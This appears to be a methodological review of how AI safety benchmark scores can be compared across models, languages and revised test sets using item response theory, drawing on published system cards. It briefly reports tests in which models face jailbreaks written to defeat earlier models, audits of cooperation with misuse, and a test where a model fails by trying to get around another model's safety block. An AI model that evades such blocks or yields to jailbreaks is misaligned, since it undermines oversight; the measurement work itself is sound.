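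The studies tested some of these assumptions. The analyses of several traits bear on the first, and splitting the panel in half bears on the third. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also set aside a random quarter of their models, estimated the item parameters from the rest, and checked how well short tests predicted the full scores of the models they had set aside. Spagliardi and colleagues ran a similar check with ten models at a time. These checks show that the parameters work fairly well for other models from the same population. But a model left out at random usually has close relatives in the panel, and the checks don't show whether the parameters still hold after a model is retrained.

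Neither Spagliardi and colleagues nor Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared item parameters before and after a safety intervention, and Ai2 describes no such comparison for BenchMIRT. Both groups limit their estimates to the models they studied. Spagliardi and colleagues warn against treating item parameters as intrinsic to the items, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say future models will need their own calibration. A developer who uses the published difficulties to compare an old model on one subset with a retrained model on another assumes that retraining left those difficulties unchanged.

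Some indirect evidence suggests that retrained models are a difficult case. Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked their 13 models under each combination of prompts and grader, leaving out the ForbiddenQuestions grader because it judged nearly everything unsafe. The three models whose ranks varied most were all fine-tuned for finance or medicine, and one of them moved across nine places. This may be partly because they were in the middle of the ranking, where a small change in score can move a model past several others in either direction.

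## Safety items that behave differently across developers and languages

The closest evidence so far to a comparison of item parameters before and after an intervention comes from studies of how safety items work for different developers' models and in different languages. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) compared developers using item-level results for 81 models from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run by Stanford University.

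HELM Safety includes four sets of harmful requests. Three had average pass rates between 92% and 94%, which left too little variation to analyze. The fourth, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67%. Two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, had graded each response on a five-point scale, and Stewart and colleagues counted a response as a pass only if both gave it the top grade. The 398 HarmBench items they analyzed consist of 199 direct requests ("standard"), 99 requests embedded in a longer scenario ("contextual") and 100 requests for copyrighted text.

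### One trait or three in HarmBench

If HarmBench measures a single tendency to refuse harmful requests, one ability per model should be enough to predict its responses. Stewart and colleagues fitted several IRT models to 80% of the responses and used them to predict the other 20%, with five random splits. They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the predicted probability of the actual result. Lower is better, and always predicting a 67% chance of passing would give about 0.63.

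| IRT model | Log-loss |
|---|---|
| One trait, two-parameter | 0.470 |
| One trait, Rasch | 0.330 |
| One trait, with a minimum chance of passing for each item | 0.322 |
| Three traits (standard, contextual, copyright) | 0.258 |
| Seven traits (one for each subject) | 0.255 |

The best one-trait model typically assigned a probability of about 72% to the actual result, compared with 77% for the three-trait model. Seven traits did barely better than three, so the data show that one trait is too few but not how many there are.

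The figure of 0.470 probably reflects a fitting problem. The Rasch model is a special case of the two-parameter model, so a well-fitted two-parameter model should match the 80% of responses used for fitting at least as closely. Judging by the reported fit statistics, it matched them much less closely. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, which used the same software on about 100 models, found that the software's discrimination estimates correlated at only 0.13 with those from another method, and switched to that method. But the case for several traits doesn't depend on these estimates. With every discrimination set equal, going from one trait to three still lowered the log-loss from 0.330 to 0.263.

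Much of the separation comes from the copyright items. Abilities on standard and contextual items correlated at 0.785, while abilities on copyright items correlated with the other two at 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorized it, which has little to do with recognizing a dangerous request. Without the copyright items, the two-trait model still outperformed the one-trait model in all five splits, but only by 0.278 to 0.293. The one-trait model was again a two-parameter model, so some of this small gap could come from the fitting too.

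### Thirteen flags or one

Stewart and colleagues then tested for differential item functioning (DIF) between 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models, which had similar overall pass rates of 87% and 89%. They sorted the models into three ability bands and ran a Mantel–Haenszel test on each item. To account for testing many items at once, they simulated 5,000 datasets without DIF, recorded the largest statistic in each, and set a cut-off that only 5% of these maximums exceeded.

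The test flagged 13 of the 398 items when models were matched on one overall ability. It flagged only 1 when they were matched on the ability for each item's type (standard, contextual or copyright). A logistic regression flagged 17 items with the first method and 2 with the second.

The flags may have arisen because the analysis combined separate traits into one score. Suppose one developer's models pass 95% of the standard and contextual items and 60% of the copyright items, while another developer's models pass 88% and 80%. Both pass about 86% overall, so the analyst treats them as equally able. A typical copyright item then looks about 1 logit easier for the second developer's models, and a typical standard or contextual item looks about 1 logit harder. The difference on copyright items disappears if the analyst compares models with the same copyright ability.

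It would also disappear if the second developer had trained its models on those very copyright prompts. That training would make all 100 items easier and raise the estimated copyright ability, so the matching would hide the effect. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that estimating abilities from the tested items can hide real differences between developers in this way. Wallin and Huang similarly warn that if a group difference shrinks after accounting for records of how people answered a question, that doesn't prove the recorded behavior caused the difference.

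The second reading would be a serious problem for an intervention. If the two sets of pass rates came from one model before and after retraining, its overall score would have barely changed, but it would now refuse fewer dangerous requests and more requests for song lyrics. An analyst who matched on the overall score would find DIF in almost every item, but would find none after matching within item types. The change is easy to see if the developer reports three pass rates.

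The fall from 13 flags to 1 also makes the difference between the two analyses look larger than it is. With an ordinary 5% cut-off for each item, the number of flags falls from 94 to 50, but chance alone would produce only about 20, so some differences between the developers probably remain within the item types. When Stewart and colleagues matched by subject instead, the strict test still flagged two items about cybercrime.

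### Small groups of related models

With 21 models in one group and 11 in the other, the test can detect only very large differences in a single item. At pass rates near 87%, the difference in log-odds between the groups has a standard error of about 1.1, so an item would have to differ by roughly 2.2 logits to be significant, even if it were the only item tested. Pass rates of 87% in one group and 43% in the other would differ by that much. ETS counts a difference of 0.64 logits as large. Finding no flagged items is therefore weak evidence that items work the same way for both developers.

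The models within each group are also closely related. The OpenAI group includes three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the Anthropic group includes Claude Opus 4 both with and without extended thinking. The test and the simulated datasets used to set its cut-off both assume that all the models are independent.

Similarities within a model family could also affect the estimated number of traits. The held-out responses come from the same 81 models as the other responses, so a habit shared by one family, such as giving in to fictional scenarios, could improve the predictions of a statistical model that includes a separate contextual trait.

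The judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, were also among the 81 models, so grading could produce DIF between developers if a judge is more lenient toward its own developer's style. Stewart and colleagues did not repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original grader. Wallin and Huang report that fitting a symmetric curve, like the two-parameter model's, to an item whose curve is asymmetric can also make the item appear to have DIF when it has none. Allowing for asymmetry removed some of the DIF in data from TIMSS, an international test of math and science.

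Botter, one of the audit's authors, also wrote *Large language model benchmarks as measurement systems* (2026), which sets out eight open problems. Stewart and colleagues rely on it for two reservations about their own methods. First, accurate predictions don't prove that an IRT model has recovered the right item parameters, especially when some grades are rare and the language models share ancestors. Second, nobody has established how well separate item estimates for each group, the choice of anchors, or the usual measures of uncertainty work for small groups of related language models. They used simpler DIF tests partly for that reason, but say the problem affects those tests too.

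### The same prompts in ten languages

A comparison between languages tests the same models on differently worded items. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, used MultiJail, a set of 315 prompts written in English and translated into nine other languages. They ran each prompt ten times in each language on 61 model configurations, and GPT-5.2 graded the 1.9 million responses. The 61 configurations cover only 16 models from five developers, because they ran most models at four sampling settings.

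Their IRT model divides the log-odds of a safe response into several parts:

log-odds = a[(θ + δ) − (b + γ + τ)]

The symbols θ, b and a mean the same as before, and the other three terms are zero in English. In another language, δ is how much more or less safe this particular model is than in English, γ is how much harder the language makes every prompt, and τ is the extra difficulty for this particular prompt, so a nonzero τ is DIF.

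A model with θ = 2 has an 88% chance of responding safely in English to a prompt with b = 0 and a = 1. If δ is −0.3, γ is 0.2 and τ is 0.5 in Swahili, the log-odds fall from 2 to 1 and the chance falls to 73%. Half of the drop in log-odds comes from the prompt, and the rest comes from the model and the language.

As with two unlinked test sets, the responses alone can't determine this split, because a change in γ can be offset by changing every prompt's τ or every model's δ. Zhang and colleagues deal with the ambiguity between γ and τ by holding τ close to zero for 40 anchor prompts. They also assume most other prompts have little DIF, so the fit keeps a large τ only if the data strongly support it.

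### What changed between languages

Zhang and colleagues found that 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English, whereas earlier studies had found models less safe in languages with little training data. The 22 included all 16 Grok configurations and all 4 from DeepSeek, so the count exaggerates how many separate models behaved this way. At a single sampling setting, 6 of the 16 models were least safe in English.

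Grok models gave unsafe responses to 22% of the English prompts and about 15% of the Swahili ones. GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese. If a benchmark switched from English to Swahili, a Grok model would appear safer and a GPT model could appear less safe, even if neither had changed. No single correction for the difficulty of Swahili would work for both. Correcting for failure to understand the prompts changed the unsafe rates by less than a percentage point, so it explains very little of the Grok result.

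Some of the largest prompt-specific effects (τ) came from bad translations. A prompt asking how to hot-wire a car had the highest τ, 8.56 in Swahili. Its τ was almost as high in Bengali, where the translation asked about warming a car, which presumably made the models less likely to refuse. Only 43% of responses to the Bengali version counted as safe. Among the 50 highest τ values with native-speaker ratings, 6 belonged to badly mistranslated prompts, compared with about 2 expected by chance.

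Across all the prompts, however, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. Native speakers reviewed 30 prompts with perfect translations and extreme τ values, and thought 12 contained an idea or a tone that didn't carry over, such as a reference to American Social Security numbers. High τ values were also more common for theft and weapons than for discrimination. Some of the variation may come from grading, since three language-model judges disagreed more often about the 100 prompts with the most extreme τ values than about the rest.

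The prompts that stand out depend partly on the baseline language. Zhang and colleagues refitted the model using each of the other nine languages as the baseline instead of English. On average, two lists of the 100 highest τ values shared about 55 entries, far more than expected by chance. Still, a developer who deleted the worst 100 would delete a rather different set after changing the baseline. The models' ability rankings were more stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.88.

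Zhang and colleagues also concluded that safety is mostly one trait. They divided the size of the largest factor in the responses by that of the second largest, and took a ratio above 3 as sufficient evidence. The ratio was 7.4 on MultiJail but only 3.3 on XSafety, another multilingual benchmark. Their conclusion is compatible with the HarmBench audit, which tested whether adding traits improves predictions at all, because one trait can dominate even when others improve predictions. MultiJail also has no block of copyright requests, and more than a quarter of the configurations were Grok models, some of them much less safe than the rest. Such a wide gap between families could make one factor look especially strong.

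The estimates were less useful when Zhang and colleagues left a developer's models out of the fitting. How often other models had responded safely to the same prompt in the same language predicted the omitted models' responses better than the IRT model did (AUC of 0.863 against 0.834). The IRT model was clearly better when the researchers held out responses at random instead.

### How many anchors were sound

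Standard purification rejected every candidate anchor, because prompts that worked the same way in one language usually did not in another. The Mantel–Haenszel test gave no usable result for about a third of the prompt-language combinations, often because an ability band had too few responses of one kind.

Zhang and colleagues instead kept the prompts with safe rates between 5% and 95%, measured how much each prompt's fitted curve differed between English and the other languages, and used the 40 with the smallest average difference as anchors. Even these were not fully invariant. Logistic regression found non-uniform DIF in an average of 3 of the 9 other languages per anchor, compared with 5.6 per unselected candidate.

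To test the procedure, they simulated responses with the same numbers of models, prompts and languages, and gave some of the prompts differential item functioning (DIF). In the two simpler conditions, every affected prompt shifted by 0.46 logits. The table shows the share of the 40 chosen anchors that had DIF, averaged over 300 simulations.

| Share of all prompts with DIF | Half harder, half easier | All harder | Mix based on the real estimates |
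|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 25% | 0.9% | 8.1% | 8.8% |
| 40% | 2.4% | 33.8% | 17.3% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 60.4% | 27.0% |

When half the prompts became harder together, the procedure did worse than the 50% that picking anchors at random would have given. It failed in the same way in the earlier example, where two of the three anchors were contaminated.

With a simple mean link, the result would shift by 0.16 logits if 34% of the anchors had moved by 0.46 logits, and by 0.28 if 60% had. Both errors are larger than the effect of retraining in the opening example, which was 0.13 to 0.15. Safety training is meant to make many prompts easier to pass at once, so the "all harder" column, with its direction reversed, is probably the closest of the three to a before-and-after comparison. The last column is less reassuring than it seems, because its DIF values came from the same anchors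 that the simulation was supposed to check. Zhang and colleagues call it a self-consistency check for that reason.

### Translated capability tests

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* tested for differential item functioning (DIF) with larger panels of models, but on math and general knowledge rather than safety. In it, 102 open models answered the 250 math problems in MGSM in 11 languages, and 103 models answered 400 general knowledge questions from Global MMLU in 7 languages. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters.

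In each MGSM comparison with English, the 63 math problems whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages served as anchors, and the other 187 were tested for differential item functioning (DIF). On average, 48.3% of those 187 showed significant DIF. On Global MMLU, the figure was 31.8%, ranging from 21% in Spanish to 69% in Swahili. The difficulty of tested items differed from English by an average of 1.14 logits on MGSM and 1.50 on Global MMLU, ignoring direction. If difficulty were the same in both languages, sampling error would produce an average difference of only about 0.2 logits for a problem that half the models solve.

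The percentage of flagged items is a poor measure of how stable a subject is across languages. The difficulty rankings of science and medical questions agreed more closely between languages than those of other subjects, yet STEM had the highest share of flagged items (45%) and the humanities had the lowest (24%). Statistical power could partly explain this, because a test with 100 models can detect a shift more easily on a question that half of them get right than on one that nearly all of them get right.

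According to an appendix to the study, classical DIF tests may not suit this setting because they compare test takers of equal ability, and language itself affects how well a model performs. If a model solves fewer problems in Telugu than in English, either the problems are harder in Telugu or the model is less able in it, so it isn't clear what equal ability would mean. The anchor analysis doesn't assume that a model has the same ability in both languages, but it does assume that the anchor items are equally difficult in both. Those anchors were chosen from the same responses that were then tested.

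A safety intervention raises the same difficulty, even though retraining doesn't change the wording of the items. As the discussion of anchors showed, we can't tell from the responses whether the model became safer in general or a large group of prompts became easier.

### Prompt formats as groups

*Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, a 2026 University of Washington dissertation, treats prompt configurations as the groups in a DIF analysis. A configuration is a particular way of presenting the task, such as a certain order and format for the answer choices. The dissertation's statistical framework, PrismEval, estimates the main effect of each formatting choice and then looks for tasks where particular combinations have unusual effects.

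The data covered five open-weight models and 6,005 configurations. The models' scores depended strongly on the configuration, and some models were more sensitive than others. Only a small set of tasks changed difficulty differently from the rest, which the dissertation attributes to ambiguity in those tasks. This pattern is more encouraging than the one for translation, because an effect similar on most tasks is much easier to correct for. Five models are too few to show how common the pattern is.

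The dissertation notes that a prompt configuration, unlike the usual groupings of people, can change both the difficulty of a task and the capability of the model. Adding a new system prompt as a safety intervention is a similar kind of change. However, rearranging answer choices isn't meant to change what a model is willing to do, so the result can't be assumed to hold for an instruction to be cautious.

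### Making the intervention the group

None of these studies groups models by whether they received a safety intervention. Zeinfeld, Faktor and colleagues are further removed from that comparison, since they compare human learners with chatbots in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*. Zhang and colleagues suggest fine-tuning models on the prompts with the largest gaps between languages, but only as future work.

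Their formula would need little adapting. With several base models tested before and after the same intervention, a developer could write

log-odds = a[(θ + δ) − (b + τ)]

and set δ and τ to zero before the intervention. Afterward, δ is the intervention's general effect on one base model, and τ is the change in one item's difficulty that all the base models share. The formula doesn't need γ, which would only duplicate the average of δ. Anchors would still have to separate δ from τ. With a single base model, τ would also include anything peculiar to that model.

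The 48.3% figure for DIF between languages can't be used to predict how many prompts retraining would affect, because translation altered the text of nearly every item, sometimes badly. The anchor simulation is more useful because it tests a procedure. Before relying on any anchors, a developer could repeat the simulation with the planned numbers of models and prompts, and with every shift in the direction the training is meant to produce.

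Wallin and Huang mention the option of giving a changed item separate parameters for each group. The item would still count toward the safety score, but it would not be used for the link.

The HELM Safety data contain two small interventions. IBM's Granite 4.0 H-Small and Granite 4.0 Micro each appear with and without the company's safety filter, Guardian. Stewart and colleagues pooled all four versions as separate models and did not compare the pairs. Two pairs are too few to reveal DIF in single items, but comparing them could show whether the filter raises pass rates equally on standard, contextual and copyright items.

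## Developers' safety reports in which the test set changed

AI companies often publish a system card with a new model, a report that includes safety test results. Readers usually want to know whether the new model is safer than the last one, but the company may have changed its tests between releases. OpenAI's main test of disallowed content is a well-documented example.

OpenAI's Standard Disallowed Content Evaluation gives models requests for things that OpenAI's policies forbid, such as hateful content or help with crimes. A language model grades the responses, and the score is the share that it does not judge unsafe. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that recent models' scores were close to perfect, so the test was no longer useful for detecting small changes. OpenAI planned to stop publishing its results and to rely on a harder set, Production Benchmarks, made up of long conversations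 that resemble real use.

OpenAI handled the switch itself well. In August 2025 it reported results on both test sets side by side, comparing gpt-5-thinking with its predecessor o3, and gpt-5-main with GPT-4o, so readers could see what had changed without linking the two sets. On the harder set, gpt-5-main did significantly better than GPT-4o on requests for help with crimes, but significantly worse on threatening hate and sexual exploitation. OpenAI's researchers read the sexual exploitation failures and judged them low in severity.

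Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gave only the Production Benchmarks, again with scores for the previous models. By July 2026, OpenAI was warning readers of its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) not to compare the scores in its table with scores from elsewhere, because its policies, graders and datasets change over time. It had also merged the "hate" and "harassment" categories. In October 2025, one version of GPT-5 scored 85% on non-violent hate and 71% on threatening harassment. A merged score for those two sets could fall between 71% and 85%, depending on how many prompts came from each.

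### Which version of the old model

OpenAI warns in its system cards that scores for older models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from the scores published at launch. The difference can be large. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August 15 and October 3 versions of ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5 Instant. More than 170 mental health experts had helped OpenAI improve the model's responses to people in distress. OpenAI made two new test sets and ran the August version on them retrospectively.

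| Test set | August version | October version | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health (new) | 27.3% | 92.6% | 3.5 |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT (new) | 50.7% | 97.6% | 3.7 |
| Sexual exploitation (largest gain on an older set) | 78.5% | 91.0% | 1.0 |
| Extremism (only decline on an older set) | 93.3% | 92.5% | −0.1 |

Across the 11 older sets, the median gain was about 0.4 logits.

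When GPT-5.1 Instant came out in November, it beat the August version of GPT-5 in every category but did slightly worse than the October version in four, including both new ones. On mental health, it was much safer than the August version but slightly less safe than the October one. OpenAI reported both comparisons. A card that compares a new model only with the latest version of the old one measures the change since the old model's last update, which may be much smaller than the change since its launch.

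### Building a test from the old model's failures

Both versions ran on the same conversations, so a difference in test difficulty cannot explain the October gains. But OpenAI says it built these sets around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. Re-running the old model does not solve the problem this creates.

Suppose an old model and a new one each answer the same 1,000 prompts. Each fails 100 of them, including 40 that both fail, so both score 90%. The developer then builds a harder test from the old model's 100 failures. The old model scores 0% on it, and the new model, which fails only the 40 shared prompts, scores 60%. Building the test from the new model's failures instead would swap the two scores.

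Both scores are correct for the prompts in the test. The comparison is misleading because the developer chose prompts on which the old model does unusually badly and left out the 60 that only the new model fails. A test of all 160 prompts that at least one of the models fails would select prompts the same way for both, and each model would score 37.5%.

The developer can also check a random sample of the 900 prompts that the old model passed. The new model fails 60 of the 900, so a sample of 150 should include about 10 failures. That scales up to about 60 new failures, which offset the 60 prompts that the new model fixed. The estimated overall change would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

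Regression to the mean also comes from choosing failures, but it is a different problem. In the example above, each model always responds to a given prompt in the same way. Suppose instead that a model has a 10% chance of failing every prompt. It fails about 100 of 1,000 prompts on the first run, and if the developer runs it on those 100 again, it passes about 90. Comparing a new model's score with the original failures would therefore show a large gain that the old model would also have made. Re-running the old model does solve this problem, because its second score already includes the improvement due to chance.

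Real test sets probably contain both prompts the old model always fails and prompts it fails only occasionally. If the old model always fails 50 of the 100 chosen prompts and passes the other 50 about 95% of the time, it will score about 48% on a fresh run. The August version's scores of 27.3% and 50.7% therefore don't rule out selection or show how strong it was. OpenAI refers to "existing models" in general, so some of the conversations may have come from failures of models other than the August version.

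The October gains may still be real. OpenAI had worked specifically on these behaviors, so large gains would be expected. There is also some evidence of improvement in real conversations, although from a later model. In early online tests, GPT-5.1 Instant gave fewer undesired responses related to emotional reliance than the August version had. The size of the gain in ordinary use is harder to infer from the test sets. Unsafe responses fell by 90% on the mental health set and 95% on the emotional reliance set, whereas OpenAI's general figure for the update is a 65% to 80% reduction in responses that fall short of what it wants.

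### Flagged errors and old jailbreaks

OpenAI's test of factual errors raises the same question. It uses conversations in which users of earlier models flagged a mistake, and measures how often a new model makes any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged ones significantly less often. Choosing conversations because they contained a flagged mistake would produce this pattern if many of them came from GPT-5.5, but so would a real improvement.

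The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, worried that the test might be biased against GPT-5.5 for this reason, but thought the result was probably fine. thezvi would have included older models as a check, which is a good idea if some of them supplied none of the conversations. If one of those models was weaker than GPT-5.5 but also repeated the flagged errors less often, selection would be the likely reason.

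OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows the effect most clearly. One of its tests uses a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) that attacker models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. GPT-5.5 Thinking resisted 11.5% of the high-risk biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol 5.8% and GPT-6 Astra 97.3%. OpenAI says the older models' low scores are expected and don't represent their performance in ordinary use.

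Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. That guards against Astra having trained on very similar attacks, but these prompts were still aimed at older models. Another test in the same card gives a better comparison because its attackers adjust their strategy to each model over several turns. Astra did better than earlier models there too, so its advantage doesn't depend on facing attacks aimed at older models.

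### Testing on ordinary conversations

A random sample of real conversations avoids selecting for failures. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI sampled past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 from users who allow this use of their data. It removed the last response from each conversation, generated a new one with each model, and had software label the results.

The two models had about the same rate of disallowed content overall. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and disallowed mental health content fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI considered only these two changes significant, at the 10% level and without correcting for the number of categories.

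The drawback is the sample size, because reliably detecting a rise from 0.05% to 0.07% at the usual 5% significance level takes about 235,000 responses from each model. A test set built around known failures can show a difference with a few hundred responses, which is a strong practical reason to use one.

Even with this method, OpenAI could not fairly check the forecasts it had made in the GPT-5.5 card, because it had changed the simulation so much since then.

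### A revised test in the Astra card

Five alignment tests also changed slightly within the Astra card itself. OpenAI published the card on September 3, 2026. On September 22, it added two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and ran the updated tests, reporting new scores for Astra and the other models in the comparison.

In one of these tests, a second model has just blocked an action as unsafe, and the tested model fails if it tries to get around the block. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 5% of runs on the original version and 7.3% on the updated one. Astra never failed either version. If OpenAI ran each version only 300 times, chance could easily account for the 2.3-point difference.

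The revision therefore doesn't affect the claim that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, but it could affect a closer comparison. GPT-5.6 Luna failed 4.3% of runs on the updated version, which is barely better than Sol's 5% on the old version but considerably better than Sol's 7.3% on the updated one. OpenAI avoided comparing scores across versions by giving new scores for all the models.

### Anthropic's new categories and xAI's old test

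Anthropic has also changed its tests while still comparing each model with an earlier one. Anthropic (2026) added "new, higher-difficulty assessments" of safeguards in its February card for Claude Opus 4.6. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated its tests on tracking and surveillance to keep up with new threats, and reported that the model performed comparably to Claude Sonnet 4.6 overall.

The choice of test categories can affect the overall score. According to *Section 8*, a summary of the appendix to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview card, Anthropic added a category for illegal and controlled substances, split self-harm and disordered eating into separate tests, and merged two tests on child exploitation. Mythos Preview gave harmless responses to 97.84% of the harmful requests, 1.4 percentage points below Opus 4.6. The two scores are comparable only if Opus 4.6's covers the same categories.

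In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, the harmless response rate on single requests was slightly lower than Claude Opus 5's, mainly because of requests about illegal substances, a newer category in the test set. Without that category, the decline would probably have been smaller or absent. The category may well have revealed a real weakness, but a reader following the overall rate across several cards couldn't distinguish that weakness from a general decline.

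xAI kept an old test instead. For xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company reused the refusal test from its Grok 4 card, an internal set of several thousand harmful requests in six languages. Reuse makes the scores easier to compare, but Grok 4.20's rate of violations rounds to zero, so the test has almost no room to show further improvement. The table of refusal results also leaves out Grok 4, so readers have to look up its score in the older card.

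The card's automated audit, which puts models in scenarios designed to draw out bad behavior, showed differences that the refusal test could not. In chat scenarios, the rate of cooperation with misuse was 19% for Grok 4, 33% for Grok 4.1 and 14% for Grok 4.20. When the system prompt encouraged misuse, the rate rose from 16% to 20% to 32% across the same three models, an increase that the zero on the refusal test does not reflect.

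### METR's longer tasks

Capability tests have the same problem. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives an unusually full account of one revision of this measure. METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, which increased the total from 170 to 228. It also changed 53 others and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours. It re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, and some needed too much work to run.

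The estimates for older models mostly fell, and those for newer models rose. A late-2023 version of GPT-4 went from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5 went from 138 minutes to 214. GPT-5's horizon was therefore 16 times GPT-4's on the old tasks and 59 times on the new ones. Dividing GPT-5's new estimate by GPT-4's old one gives 25, which is wrong for both sets of tasks.

METR had also moved to new testing software, so it ran three models on every combination of old and new tasks and software. The table shows the models' time horizons in minutes.

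| Model | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, old software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

With either software, the new tasks lowered GPT-4o's estimate, left Claude 3.7 Sonnet's about the same and raised o3's, so no single correction in minutes or percent would work for all three models. These estimates have wide margins of error, but the pattern fits Costa's finding that the revision changed the size of the unit.

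The revision also made progress appear faster. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and considers the new set better overall. Most of the new estimates were within the old confidence intervals, but this is less reassuring than it sounds, because METR calculated those intervals as if it had drawn an entirely new set of tasks, and the two sets have most of their tasks in common.

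Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used item response theory to check how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily on either side of that range. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may partly explain why GPT-4's estimate moved so much, since a small change in measured ability in the flat range corresponds to a large change in minutes.

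In February, METR (2026) described the larger set as nearly saturated. In March, METR (2026) explained that saturation was making the results more sensitive to analysis choices, and that fixing one modeling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones. Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has included a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

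METR published another update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and models are weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. A change in task content like this is harder to correct for than a change in task length.

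### Replacing a saturated test

thezvi complains that many of the measurements in the GPT-5.6 card are incompatible with those in earlier cards, which makes it hard to tell whether a score is good. In *GPT 5.5*, a review of the previous card, thezvi proposed that all the labs run every test that any of them runs.

The developers' reason for replacing tests is also good. Suppose a model passes 99.5% of 1,000 prompts and its successor passes 99.9%. Failures have fallen from five to one, too small a change to distinguish from chance if the two results are independent. Models can soon pass nearly all of the replacement tests too. OpenAI added automated prompt-injection tests to the GPT-5.6 card in August 2026, and a month later Astra resisted 99.79% of one kind of attack and 99.99% of another.

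But a saturated test can still detect a decline. If the pass rate on those 1,000 prompts fell from 99.5% to 97%, failures would rise from 5 to 30, which would very rarely happen by chance. This is a reason to keep running the old set even when it can no longer measure improvement.

OpenAI reports scores on two versions of HealthBench, its test of health advice. It considers the original close to its useful limit and recommends the newer one, HealthBench Professional. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 8.7 points over GPT-5.5 on the newer version and 0.4 on the original. OpenAI gives more weight to the newer version because gains on it have better predicted gains on other tests, but readers who disagree can use the original scores.

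Running every lab's tests on every lab's models would mean more models had scores on both the old and new tests, which would link the tests more reliably, but it wouldn't remove the effect of selection. If OpenAI built a test from its own model's failures, a competitor's model that was no safer overall would probably score higher on it than OpenAI's model, just as the new model did in the example with 1,000 prompts.
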